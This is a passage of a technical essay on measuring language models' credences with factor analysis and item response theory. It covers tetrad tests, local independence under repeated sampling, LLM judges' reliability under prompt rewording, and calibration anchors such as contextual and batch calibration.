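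The opposite error, rejecting a single factor that exists, can happen when the relation between belief and answer is curved. Ying and colleagues work through an example in which two of four indicators depend on both the factor and its square. The covariance between those two indicators then contains an extra term, equal to the product of their coefficients on the square times the variance of the square. If the factor follows a normal distribution with variance 1, its square has a variance of 2, so coefficients of 0.3 add 0.3 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.18. This is almost the same as the 0.20 from the shared betting format, even though all four answers here depend only on one belief. Stated probabilities that bunch above 90% could easily produce such a curve.

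*Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types* (2020) proves that the equalities still hold if one of the four indicators is binary or otherwise non-linear, provided the other three are linear and normally distributed. For tables in which several prompts respond non-linearly to the factor, Ying and colleagues propose a more general test. It searches for transformations of prompts 3 and 4 that make each respond to the factor exactly as prompt 2 does. If one factor explains everything, then prompt 2 and the two transformed prompts must have the same average at every value of prompt 1.

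### What the parameters reveal about a prompt

A loading is the slope of an answer on the factor, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define as the covariance between the answer and the factor divided by the factor's variance. A loading of 0.5 means that the answer's log-odds rise by 0.5 when the factor rises by 1. If the language model replies "90%" to a prompt for every patient, that prompt has a loading of zero because the answers don't depend on the case.

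A prompt with a low loading can still be informative. Doubling the temperature halves both the loading of a yes-or-no prompt and its residuals. The information in a prompt depends on its squared loading divided by its residual variance, and that ratio stays the same.

The intercept measures how much a prompt tends to produce high or low answers regardless of the case. Suppose two yes-or-no questions both have a loading of 1, but the first has an intercept of 0 and the second has an intercept of 1.5. For a case with a factor value of 0, the probability of "Yes" is 0.50 on the first question and 0.82 on the second, so the second wording has a yes-bias relative to the first. The intercepts can't establish which wording is unbiased, because the zero point of the factor is arbitrary. Intercepts also drop out of every covariance, so a yes-bias of any size leaves the tetrad equalities intact.

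A large residual variance means that the prompt's answers depend on something besides the factor, whether sampling noise or case-by-prompt effects. For example, Xia and colleagues asked a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model which metal has the symbol Ti, using ten wordings of the instruction to answer. The model's answers were equivalent every time, but its stated confidence was 1.00 after five wordings and 0.00 after the other five. Sampling noise can't explain this, because the model always produced the most probable next token. For a chemistry question put to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of "True" also switched between 0 and 1 depending on the wording, while stated confidence was 0.95 after all ten wordings.

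These cases are unusual, since stated confidence hardly changed on average in that experiment. But a small average change across questions doesn't rule out a large change on one of them, which matters to someone who wants to know the credence in one proposition.

### Factor scores and plain averages

Once the parameters are known, they can turn a row of answers into an estimate of the factor. The usual estimate, called a factor score, first subtracts each prompt's intercept and then weights the prompt by its loading divided by its residual variance. In the four-prompt example without the shared betting format, let every residual variance be 0.5. The weights are then 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0, and the score is

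score = (2.0 d₁ + 1.6 d₂ + 1.2 d₃ + 1.0 d₄) / 5.5

where d is an answer minus its prompt's intercept. The divisor is 1 plus the sum of each weight times its loading. A case whose answers fit a factor value of exactly 1 gets a score of 0.82, because the formula pulls uncertain estimates towards the average case.

A plain average often does nearly as well. Its reliability under a one-factor model is the coefficient omega, which *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents, gives as

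ω = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of residual variances]

Here the plain average has a reliability of 2.9² / (2.9² + 2.0) = 0.81, against 0.82 for the factor score. The gap is larger when one prompt is much noisier than the others. If the first prompt's residual variance were 4.0, its weight in the factor score would drop from 2.0 to 0.25. The plain average's reliability would fall to 0.60, and the factor score's to 0.73.

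The average and the factor score also differ in how they respond to missing answers. Suppose three prompts have intercepts of 0 and a fourth, with a strong yes-bias, has an intercept of 2. For a case with a factor value of 0 and no residuals, the average is 0.5 if the language model answers all four prompts and 0 if it refuses the fourth. The factor score is 0 in both cases.

Rankings by total score and by factor score can differ most at the extremes. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed benchmark answers from more than 4,000 language models. The official ranking and the ranking by a general ability factor correlated at 0.86, but only one model in the official top 1% was also in the top 1% by the factor. The factor scores came from a larger statistical model that also accounted for model size, type of training and contributor, so the change of weights explains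 only part of the difference between the rankings.

### Local independence in a machine with fixed weights

Someone who takes two tests after a sleepless night may do worse on both, and the two residuals will then correlate for a reason unrelated to the tests. Separately sampled answers from a language model with fixed weights share no noise, because each is a fresh random draw from a distribution that the weights, the prompt and the software settings determine.

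Only systematic case-by-prompt effects can therefore make the residuals of two prompts correlate, which would violate local independence. For example, if the model accepts bets more readily for old patients than for young ones, regardless of what it believes, all the betting prompts will have high residuals for old patients and low residuals for young ones.

Hardy and colleagues derive the size of this effect. If an omitted variable z moves prompt j by b_j and prompt k by b_k, it adds

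b_j b_k var(z)

to the covariance of their residuals. In their data z is a trait of a whole model, such as its tendency to follow formatting instructions. In a table of beliefs it would be a feature of the case. If age has this effect on bets, and an age difference of one standard deviation moves each of two bets by 0.45, it adds 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, which is the amount in the worked example.

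More repetitions reduce the noise in each residual but don't change the covariance between residuals, so the *correlation* between them rises. With residual variances of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.20, the correlation is 0.40. If half of each variance is sampling noise, averaging many runs pushes the correlation towards 0.80. Agreement between runs is therefore not evidence that a factor model fits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports correlations of 0.965 or above between scores from separate runs, and presents this as stability of generation, separate from whether its factors generalise.

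The argument about noise holds only if the researcher samples the answers separately. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five pieces of reasoning about the same case and then give five probabilities after each piece. About half the variance in a model's probabilities for one case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a researcher put every prompt after the same piece of reasoning, all the answers would share that variation, and the factor would look stronger than it does across independent conversations. That design makes sense only for measuring the belief in one particular conversation.

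When prompts are worded similarly, the factor they share can also partly reflect their format. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 in two slightly different ways, on 100 queries, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Xia and colleagues used seven more varied prompts. Five asked for a number, on different scales or with words such as "certainty" in place of "probability", and two asked for a phrase such as "Highly Likely". The numerical prompts tended to correlate more with one another than with the verbal ones. A set of only numerical prompts might therefore pass every test for a single factor, but that factor would combine the model's belief with any effects specific to giving numbers.

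### Looking for the misfit

After fitting a one-factor model, a researcher can subtract the correlations it implies from the observed ones. Large differences show which pairs of prompts the factor fails to explain. The modification index tests each pair by estimating how much the fit would improve if the model allowed that pair's residuals to correlate. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The expected parameter change estimates the size and sign of the missing correlation. As Hardy and colleagues explain, a positive value means that the two prompts are more strongly associated than the factor implies, and a negative value means that they are less strongly associated.

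Sixteen prompts form 120 pairs, so about six would exceed the 3.84 threshold by chance even if the model were correct. The index for a real violation also grows in proportion to the number of cases, which makes trivial violations statistically significant in a large table. The expected parameter change is the better guide to whether a violation matters. Neither figure identifies the cause, because a shared format, overlapping wording and a shared curve can all affect them in the same way.

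Tetrad tests have similar problems with sample size and the number of comparisons. Sixteen prompts give 5,460 differences between tetrad products, most of them redundant. A simple precaution, described in *Algebraic Factor Analysis*, is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Bollen and Ting (1998), in *Bootstrapping a Test Statistic for Vanishing Tetrads*, found that the statistic for a joint test of many equalities departs further from its theoretical distribution as the sample gets smaller and the number of equalities grows. They therefore estimated the distribution by resampling the data. Hipp and Bollen (2003), in *Model Fit in Structural Equation Models with Censored, Ordinal, and Dichotomous Variables*, extended the tests to ratings and yes-or-no answers.

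The tests can also help check the direction of dependence. Some indicators make up a variable instead of resulting from it, as income and education make up social status. Bollen and Ting (2000), in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, use tetrads to distinguish the two kinds. The total of someone's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar is also made up of its indicators, so their covariances need not satisfy the tetrad equalities.

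Reliability coefficients cannot replace these tests. In the four-prompt example, with residual variances of 0.5, coefficient alpha is 0.79. Adding the residual covariance of 0.20 between the two bets raises alpha to 0.81, even though the factor's share of the total score's variance falls from 0.81 to 0.78.

Most published analyses rely on overall indices of fit, which can contradict one another. The table shows three indices for two one-factor models, one from the benchmark data of Hardy and colleagues and one from *Objective Structured Assessment of Debriefing (OSAD) in simulation-based medical education*. The latter paper tested a German form for rating how well instructors discuss a medical simulation with trainees afterwards.

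| Index | What it measures | Usual standard | AI benchmarks | Debriefing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Misfit per degree of freedom | At most 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.146 |
| CFI | Improvement over a model with no correlations | At least 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| SRMR | Typical gap between observed and implied correlations | At most 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.086 |

On the benchmark data, the one-factor model fits well by the RMSEA but clearly fits poorly by the other two indices. The RMSEA can be low even when the total misfit is large, because it divides that misfit by the degrees of freedom, and a one-factor model of 30 items already has 405 of them. Hardy and colleagues add that the usual standards for good fit come from simulations with fewer items and at most about 500 respondents. When they shuffled which benchmark each item belonged to and refitted their models, the more flexible ones, with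 several factors, could still fit well, so a good fit didn't show that the items were grouped correctly.

In the debriefing study, the RMSEA follows from a chi-square of 31.08 with 14 degrees of freedom and 57 debriefings:

√[(31.08 − 14) / (14 × 57)] = 0.146

A version of the index based on resampling gave 0.038, which is on the other side of the usual cutoff. With so few rows, the index can support either conclusion.

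Parallel analysis estimates how many factors the data need. It compares the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much variance each successive dimension accounts for, with those of random data of the same size, and keeps only the dimensions whose eigenvalues are larger than the random ones. It can distinguish the two sets of six prompts that both had an alpha of 0.77. In the set where all pairs correlate equally, the first eigenvalue is 2.8 and the rest are 0.64. In the set with two unrelated groups of three, the first two eigenvalues are both 2.8. Random data would give values near 1 in a large sample, so parallel analysis finds one factor in the first set and two in the second.

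Parallel analysis can miss smaller departures from the one-factor model. In the four-prompt example with the shared betting format, the second eigenvalue is only about 0.67, so parallel analysis would report a single factor, even though one tetrad product is 0.40 and the other two are 0.24. In the debriefing study, it also indicated one factor, but the chi-square test rejected the one-factor model (p = 0.005).

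### How the choice of cases makes or hides a factor

A factor, like a reliability coefficient, depends on which cases the researcher includes. The next table keeps the four prompts, their residual variances of 0.5 and the extra 0.20 between the two bets, and changes only how much the cases differ on the factor.

| Variance of the factor | Correlation of prompts 1 and 2 | Affected tetrad product divided by the other two |
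|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 1.2 |

The prompts seem to agree closely when the cases mix obvious truths with obvious falsehoods (bottom row), and the flaw in the bets almost disappears. When the cases are about equally uncertain for the language model (top row), the same prompts seem barely related and the flaw dominates. The loadings in log-odds are identical in all three rows. Standardised loadings, which researchers often report, are correlations between the prompts and the factor, and they do change with the cases.

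Mixing two extreme groups can even create a factor. Suppose half the patients are healthy twenty-year-olds and half are on dialysis. Every prompt would separate the two groups, so all the prompts would correlate strongly. Their covariances would satisfy the tetrad equalities exactly even if the answers to different prompts were unrelated within each group. A test of graded belief therefore has to include many cases between the extremes, and the factor should still appear when the researcher analyses the groups separately.

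The parameters should also be the same in each group. Sühr and colleagues discuss this condition, called measurement invariance, in an argument against giving human personality tests to language models. It requires answers to have the same distribution in every group when the latent variable is held constant. In the kidney disease example, an old patient and a young one with the same factor value should get the same answers on average. *Plausible but Not Valid* describes the usual three steps, which check that the groups have the same factor structure, then the same loadings, and finally the same intercepts. If the loadings are the same but a bet's intercept is higher for old patients, the bet still ranks patients correctly within each age group but exaggerates the difference between the groups.

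Researchers often compare loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 count as a fair match. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that random factor solutions could exceed 0.85 on a questionnaire with 17 items and three factors. With a single factor and positive loadings, 0.85 is even easier to reach. If four prompts had loadings of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for old patients and the same values in reverse order for young ones, the coefficient would be 1.96 / 2.25 = 0.87. That counts as a fair match, even though the best prompt for each group is the worst for the other.

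## Item response models for choices, ratings and stated probabilities

The linear one-factor model suits answers that already come as log-odds, such as token probabilities. It does not suit a bet that the language model either accepts or declines, because an answer of 1 or 0 has no finite log-odds. A straight line fitted to the ones and zeros would have to give the probability of accepting, but for extreme cases it falls below 0 or rises above 1. Bürkner (2019), in *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan*, therefore calls a linear model invalid for predicting probabilities.

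A linear analysis of yes-or-no answers can also find factors that do not exist. Suppose four prompts all depend on one credence, and the language model answers "Yes" to each prompt when its credence exceeds that prompt's threshold. The thresholds differ, so it answers "Yes" in 80%, 70%, 30% and 20% of cases. The first two prompts then have a covariance of 0.14, and so do the last two. The three tetrad products are 0.0196, 0.0036 and 0.0036. A one-factor model requires them to be equal, so it fits badly. A researcher might conclude that lenient and strict prompts measure different things, although one credence determines every answer.

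A linear model of five-point ratings assumes that each step on the scale covers the same amount of belief. With percentages, a language model that already answers "99%" has almost no room to go higher, so the relation between belief and answer flattens near 100. Converting to log-odds straightens the curve but leaves "100%" without a finite value. Replacing it with 99.99% gives 9.2, and replacing it with 99.9% gives 6.9. An answer of "95%" is only 2.9 on the same scale, so this arbitrary choice can dominate the analysis.

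Item response models keep the single latent variable but replace the straight line with a response function, which gives the probability of each possible answer at each value of that variable. Each answer format has its own response function.

### Yes-or-no prompts and their switching points

For a binary prompt j and a case i, the two-parameter logistic model is

P(Yes) = σ(λ_j (f_i − b_j))

where σ turns log-odds into a probability, λ_j is the loading and b_j is the value of the latent variable at which "Yes" and "No" are equally likely. In the notation of the linear model, b_j = −ν_j / λ_j. The one-parameter model is the same except that all prompts share one loading.

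In an ability test, b is the difficulty of a question. When the latent variable is a belief, b is the level of belief at which the language model switches its answer. If f is the log-odds of a credence, σ(b) is that switching point as a probability. This reading of f needs separate justification, but it makes the parameters easier to follow. A high switching point makes "Yes" rarer without making the question harder, and the question need not have a correct answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), for example, fits an item response model to language models' ratings on a personality questionnaire, which has no answer key.

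The loading measures how abruptly the answer changes as the credence changes. With a switching point of 0.50 and a loading of 2, the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.10 at a credence of 0.25 to 0.90 at a credence of 0.75. With a loading of 10, the same rise occurs between 0.45 and 0.55. With a loading of 1 and the same switching point, the probability of "Yes" equals the credence. The normalised bridge principle, which takes the credence directly from the token probabilities, is therefore equivalent to assuming that the prompt has a loading of 1 and a switching point of 0.50. A negated question ("Is the patient free of the disease?") should have a negative loading, although in an ability test a negative loading would be a sign of a faulty question.

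Bürkner notes that real items often violate the one-parameter model's assumption of equal loadings. But loadings can also be unstable. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted both models to the answers of about 100 language models on translated benchmarks. For mathematics problems in 11 languages, agreement between languages (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.53 for item difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. These parameters describe differences between models, so they don't show how one model's prompts behave. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a loading estimated in English holds in translation.

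Token probabilities can go into the same model. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, in effect count a probability of 0.8 as 0.8 of one answer and 0.2 of the other, so they can combine probabilities with right-or-wrong records. Their method requires both kinds of data to have the same average at a given value of the latent variable. They warn that a token probability under one prompt may differ from the rate at which a reasoning system reaches that answer under another. In a study of credence, it is safer to give token probabilities and sampled answers separate columns, each with its own loading and switching point.

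A researcher can aim for a particular switching point by choosing the payoffs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) builds families of decision prompts from a single threshold, p*. One of its bets risks 100 points to win 100(1 − p*)/p*, so an agent maximizing expected points should accept if its credence is above p*. This threshold is the nominal switching point, which may differ from the fitted one, where the language model actually switches.

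Suppose a language model is offered two such bets about one patient. The first wins 100 points or loses 100, and the second wins 456 or loses 100, so the nominal switching points are 0.50 and 0.18. Suppose also that the fitted switching points equal the nominal ones and both loadings are 2. The language model answers "No" to the first bet and "Yes" to the second, which suggests a credence between 0.18 and 0.50. The probability of this pair of answers is 0.05 at a credence of 0.05, peaks at 0.67 when the credence is 0.32, and falls to 0.15 at a credence of 0.70.

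Two refusals would suggest a credence below 0.18, and two acceptances a credence above 0.50. No credence would justify accepting the first bet and declining the better one, and the item response model gives that pair of answers a probability of at most 0.03. If the pair appeared in a fifth of cases, either the loadings would have to be much lower or the answers would depend on something other than the belief.

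### Ratings and stated probabilities

A rating scale with five options has four switching points, one for each step up the scale. The graded response model, which statisticians also call an ordered logit, applies the logistic curve to each step:

P(rating of k or higher) = σ(λ_j (f_i − b_jk))

The probability of a particular rating is the difference between two neighbouring curves. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that random noise shifts the latent value and that the rating depends on which band the shifted value falls into. A larger loading means less noise.

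The table gives an invented example with a loading of 2 and a case with a credence of 0.30.

| Rating | Credences between its switching points | Probability of this rating |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Somewhat unlikely | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.239 |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.671 |
| Somewhat likely | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.073 |
| Very likely | Above 0.90 | 0.002 |

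The item response model estimates the bands' unequal widths from the data instead of assuming that "Somewhat unlikely" is one unit above "Very unlikely". It can't estimate a switching point for an option that the language model never chooses. Choi and colleagues point out that a judge that gives only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale yields two switching points instead of four, so its parameters aren't comparable with those of a judge that uses the whole scale.

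For stated probabilities, the usual choice is a beta distribution, which covers only the range from 0 to 1. It has a mean m and a precision φ:

stated probability ~ Beta(mφ, (1 − m)φ), with m = σ(λ_j f_i + ν_j)

The variance is m(1 − m)/(φ + 1), so the answers vary less as the mean approaches 0 or 1. With φ = 20, the standard deviation is 0.11 at a mean of 0.50 and 0.05 at a mean of 0.95. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the second case would put about 15% of the answers above 1.

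The intercept ν has the same meaning as in the linear model. A loading above 1 means that the language model's stated probabilities are more extreme than its credences, both toward 0 and toward 1. With a loading of 2 and an intercept of 0, a credence of 0.80 is stated as 0.94 on average, and a credence of 0.20 as 0.06. The precision φ, which has no counterpart in the binary model, measures how tightly the stated probabilities cluster around their mean for cases with the same credence.

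The original beta model (Noel and Dauvier, 2007) has no separate loadings, so it assumes that every item has the same discrimination, as *β³-IRT* (2019) points out. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, use a version with a loading and a precision for each test. Their version also handles answers of exactly 0 or 1, which the beta distribution excludes. A graded model gives the probabilities that an answer is 0, 1 or in between, and the beta distribution covers only the answers in between. Both parts share a latent variable and loading. This seems preferable for a language model that often writes "100%", because the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary replacement for exact zeros and ones.

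*An extended two-parameter logistic item response model to handle continuous responses* lists mismatched assumptions as a possible problem with the beta model. One likely mismatch is that language models round their answers. If a language model only writes 85%, 90% or 95%, a smooth distribution describes its answers badly, and it may be better to treat the three numbers as ordered ratings.

### Where a set of prompts measures well

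Whether a prompt is informative depends on the credence of the case. A bet with a switching point of 0.18 reveals almost nothing about a patient whom the language model considers 90% likely to be ill, because it will accept the bet anyway. The information function expresses this. It is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at each value of the latent variable. High curvature means that the answers fit a narrow range of values much better than the rest. For a binary prompt, the function is

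I(f) = λ² P(1 − P)

where P is the probability of "Yes". It peaks at the switching point, where it equals λ²/4. If local independence holds, the information from different prompts adds up, and the standard error of the estimated latent value is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

Compare two sets of four bets, all with loadings of 2.

| Switching points | Information at credence 0.10 | At 0.50 | At 0.90 |
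|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.33 | 2.33 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 0.10, 0.33, 0.67, 0.90 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.19 |

The first set is better for unlikely events and nearly useless for likely ones. At a credence of 0.90, its standard error would be almost 8 log-odds. In practice, the language model would accept all four bets, so its answers would not distinguish a credence of 0.80 from one of 0.99. More bets with switching points below 0.33 would hardly help. Smolin and Wilder, who use all three response functions, set nominal thresholds from 5% to 33.3% in their bets and instructed decisions, so other prompts have to provide most of the information about high credences.

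A higher loading makes the peak in a prompt's information taller but narrower. If two prompts both have a switching point of 0.50, one with a loading of 6 gives nine times as much information as one with a loading of 2 at a credence of 0.50, but only about 4% as much at a credence of 0.20.

Merkle and colleagues use information functions to choose each person's next test based on the results so far. Prompts could be chosen the same way. After a "No" at 0.50 and a "Yes" at 0.18, the most informative next bet would have a switching point near 0.32, which means risking 100 points to win about 212. This method depends on good parameter estimates. When Dhar and colleagues used the one- and two-parameter models to pick the more informative half of the mathematics problems, the two selections typically overlapped by 0.40, on a measure where random selections would score about 0.33.

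### From answers to a credence

The researcher knows neither the prompts' parameters nor the cases' latent values. One approach, used by Takayama and Shimizu, is to estimate all of them together, alternating between the two groups until the estimates settle. With a small, fixed number of prompts, errors in the estimated latent values distort the estimates of the prompt parameters. Adding cases doesn't remove this distortion, because each new case adds another unknown latent value.

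Marginal likelihood estimation avoids this by giving the latent variable a distribution over the cases, p(f), and averaging over it. The likelihood of one row of answers is

L_i = ∫ p(f) × P(answer 1 | f) × P(answer 2 | f) × … df

Local independence justifies multiplying the probabilities. The computer replaces the integral with a weighted sum over a grid of values, then searches for the loadings, switching points and distribution p(f) that maximize the product of all the rows' likelihoods. The latent value of an individual case is not a parameter in this search.

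Those values come in a second step. With the parameters fixed, Bayes' theorem gives each case a posterior distribution proportional to p(f) times the probability of that case's answers. The table shows this calculation for the patient with a "No" at 0.50 and a "Yes" at 0.18, on a grid of only four credences.

| Credence | Share of all cases | P(No to first bet) | P(Yes to second bet) | Posterior |
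|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.997 | 0.054 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.941 | 0.565 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.692 | 0.902 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.997 | 0.02 |

Multiplying the three middle columns in each row and adding the products gives 0.31, the likelihood of this pair of answers. Dividing each product by 0.31 gives the posterior, which has a mean of 0.28. If the four credences were equally common among the patients, the same two answers would give a mean of 0.32, so the estimate for one patient depends partly on the other patients. More prompts would weaken that dependence.

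Fixing the parameters at their best estimates ignores the uncertainty about them. A fully Bayesian analysis puts prior distributions on the parameters as well and samples all the unknowns together. Choi and colleagues fit their model this way.

### AI judges under small changes of wording

Choi and colleagues studied language models as judges, a common use in which one model rates another's output. The latent variable is the quality of the rated text or image as it appears to the judge, and the indicators are ratings under four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs and adjectives. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated summaries, dialogue replies, answers to users and generated images. In their item response model, each version of the prompt had its own loading and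 switching points, but the quality of a given text or image was the same across versions.

They set two standards. Reliability, the share of variance in the estimated qualities that isn't estimation error, had to be at least 0.70. Prompt variation, which is how much the spread of estimated quality among items with the same rating varies between the four prompts, relative to its average, had to be at most 0.10. No model met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o came close on summaries, where it met both for relevance, consistency and fluency, but its prompt variation for coherence was 0.29. For the consistency of summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash met the standard for prompt variation (0.07) but not for reliability (0.55).

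Some of these results match what the information function predicts. Judges used a yes-or-no scale, which has a single switching point, to rate whether a dialogue reply was understandable, and reliability was only 0.34 to 0.53. When GPT-4o rated how natural replies were, going from three options to five raised its reliability from 0.57 to 0.95. Seven options brought no consistent further gain. However, reliability on another yes-or-no criterion reached 0.70 to 0.73, so a single switching point doesn't always make reliability as low as it was for understandability.

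The image ratings are the more important warning for anyone measuring credences. Their reliability was high, from 0.80 to 0.96, but their correlations with human ratings were close to zero. The four prompts measured something in common, but apparently not what people mean by image quality. The prompts were also almost identical, so any quirk of the original wording would affect all four and become part of the latent variable. Choi and colleagues treat a full rewording as a new instrument that needs its own test. A study of credence has to include such rewordings from the start, because its purpose is to test whether different instruments measure the same belief.

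### When ten answers count as one

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) examined repeated answers to the same prompt. Seven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether responses to 250 reasoning questions agreed with the reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. Human labels identified which responses were correct.

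The standard analysis is a latent class model, in which the latent variable has only two values, correct and incorrect. It treats the number of acceptances out of ten as binomial, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. This assumes that the ten judgments are independent once the true label is fixed. In fact they were strongly correlated. With a correlation of ρ between judgments of the same item, N judgments are worth

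N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the dataset with a balanced mix of correct and incorrect responses, which supplied 150 of the 250 questions, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. The formula never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judgments the researcher collects.

In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the binomial model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate (how often a judge accepts an incorrect response) missed the rate computed from the human labels. The binomial model also underestimated the total error rate in all 42. If judgments were independent, a judge with a false acceptance rate of 0.2 would accept an incorrect response ten times out of ten only about once in ten million items. When a judge does accept an incorrect response all ten times, the binomial model therefore treats the response as correct and estimates that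 the judge is almost never wrong.

Zhang and Martinez replace the binomial with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each item has its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution around the average for its class. This adds one parameter, the correlation, which generally takes at least five judgments per item to estimate. On the balanced data, coverage for the false acceptance rate rose from 0 to 90%, but the intervals became about twelve times as wide. On the harder dataset, coverage was 57%, mostly because of settings in which the judges accepted incorrect responses at least as often as correct ones. The correction is also incomplete when the correlation is very high. In simulations with ten judgments per item and a correlation of 0.90, a simpler type of interval for the share of correct responses covered the true value 44% of the time under the beta-binomial model, compared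 with 20% under the binomial model.

Some of this correlation is useful if the goal is to measure the language model's credence rather than the truth. A model that firmly believes a wrong answer should accept it every time, and a latent variable for belief would account for that agreement. But a case-by-prompt effect could equally produce it, and ten repetitions of one prompt can't distinguish these explanations.

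Treating repetitions as separate indicators can make the posterior overconfident, as the two bets show. Suppose the language model gives the same pair of answers ten times. If the analyst multiplies all twenty probabilities together, the posterior probability of a credence of 0.40 rises from 0.40 to 0.77, and credences of 0.05 and 0.80 are nearly ruled out. But if the ten repetitions carry only as much information as 1.1 independent ones, the posterior should hardly change. A better model would enter each prompt's count of acceptances once, as a beta-binomial variable whose mean follows that prompt's logistic curve, so that further repetitions of one bet can't outweigh the answers to the others.

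## Fixing the zero and the unit of the scale

A one-factor model orders the cases by belief, but it doesn't show which case has a credence of 0.5. Suppose a fit gives three patients factor values of −1, 0 and 1, and a yes-or-no prompt has a loading of 1 and an intercept of 0. If we read the factor values as log-odds, the credences are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. If we double the factor values and subtract 2, they become −4, −2 and 0. Changing the prompt's loading to 0.5 and its intercept to 1 then keeps the predicted answers the same, since 1 + 0.5 × (−4) is still −1 for the first patient. But the credences are now 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50.

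In general, if f = c + kg, then

ν_j + λ_j f = (ν_j + λ_j c) + (λ_j k) g

so a new zero (c) and a new unit (k) only change the intercepts and loadings. This works for every prompt at once, so no table of answers can determine c or k, however large it is. The same is true of item response models, where the switching points move together with the cases. If every prompt could have a rising response curve of any shape, a researcher could bend the scale as well, and only the order of the cases would remain.

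If the log-odds model holds, only two numbers are missing for the whole table. A researcher who knows one prompt's intercept and loading can convert that prompt's answers into credences, and the fit then gives the parameters of all the other prompts. An anchor is an assumption or a reference measurement that supplies one or both of the missing numbers.

Suppose a language model, asked about kidney disease in a patient, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90. The log-odds are 2.20, so ignoring noise, the belief is f = (2.20 − ν)/λ. The following anchors give different values for ν and λ, and therefore different credences.

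### Blank inputs

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring a prompt's bias with an input that has no content. They gave GPT-3 two labelled film reviews followed by "N/A" in place of a third, and it gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". For this prompt, that subtracts ln(0.618/0.382) = 0.48 from the log-odds of "Positive" for every review, so a probability of 0.70 drops to 0.59.

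In the factor model, the log-odds for a blank input are ν + λf, where f is the model's belief about the blank case. They equal the intercept ν only if f is zero, which means equal credence in both answers. The method doesn't estimate the loading λ. If a blank medical record gets "Yes" with a probability of 0.70, the correction lowers the patient's probability from 0.90 to 0.79, which is right only if the loading is 1.

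Even odds are reasonable for a blank film review but not for a blank medical record. If a model's estimate of a disease's base rate is 0.10, its credence that a patient with a blank record has the disease should also be 0.10. Contextual calibration would treat this base rate as a bias and raise the credence to 0.50 for every patient now at 0.10.

Zhao and colleagues judged the method by accuracy, which rose by up to 30 percentage points. Accuracy depends only on which side of the zero each case falls, so the improvement is not evidence about the unit. The zero also varied with the choice of blank input. On film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the blank input and 79.4% with "the man."

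Blank inputs can also have content by accident. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) put "N/A" in both halves of a task about whether a sentence answers a question. The model leaned towards yes, probably because the two halves matched. The paper proposed subtracting the average score over a batch of real cases instead of the score on a blank input. This assumes that the average case is at even odds, which is reasonable for a benchmark with equal numbers of each answer but not for 500 patients with a rare disease.

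On balanced test sets, subtracting the batch average works much better than contextual calibration. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and found 45 test conditions in which a model gave mostly the same label whatever the text. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Subtracting the batch average almost automatically restores the balance between labels, and it did so in all 45 conditions, but it restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the corrected scores contained no information about the text, so those prompts in effect had a loading of zero, which changing the intercept cannot fix.

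Bhatt and Ivanova found in *RBCorr* (2026) that contextual calibration reduced the bias of two Llama 3.1 models on all four of their yes-or-no datasets but increased it on all four sets of four-option questions. Their own method estimates the bias from labelled questions with equal numbers of each answer. Its corrections kept most of their benefit in only 10% of transfers to another prompt and 22% of transfers to another dataset. The poor transfer between prompts is unsurprising, because the factor model allows each prompt its own intercept. The poor transfer between datasets is a more serious problem for the model, which assumes that a prompt's intercept is the same for every case.

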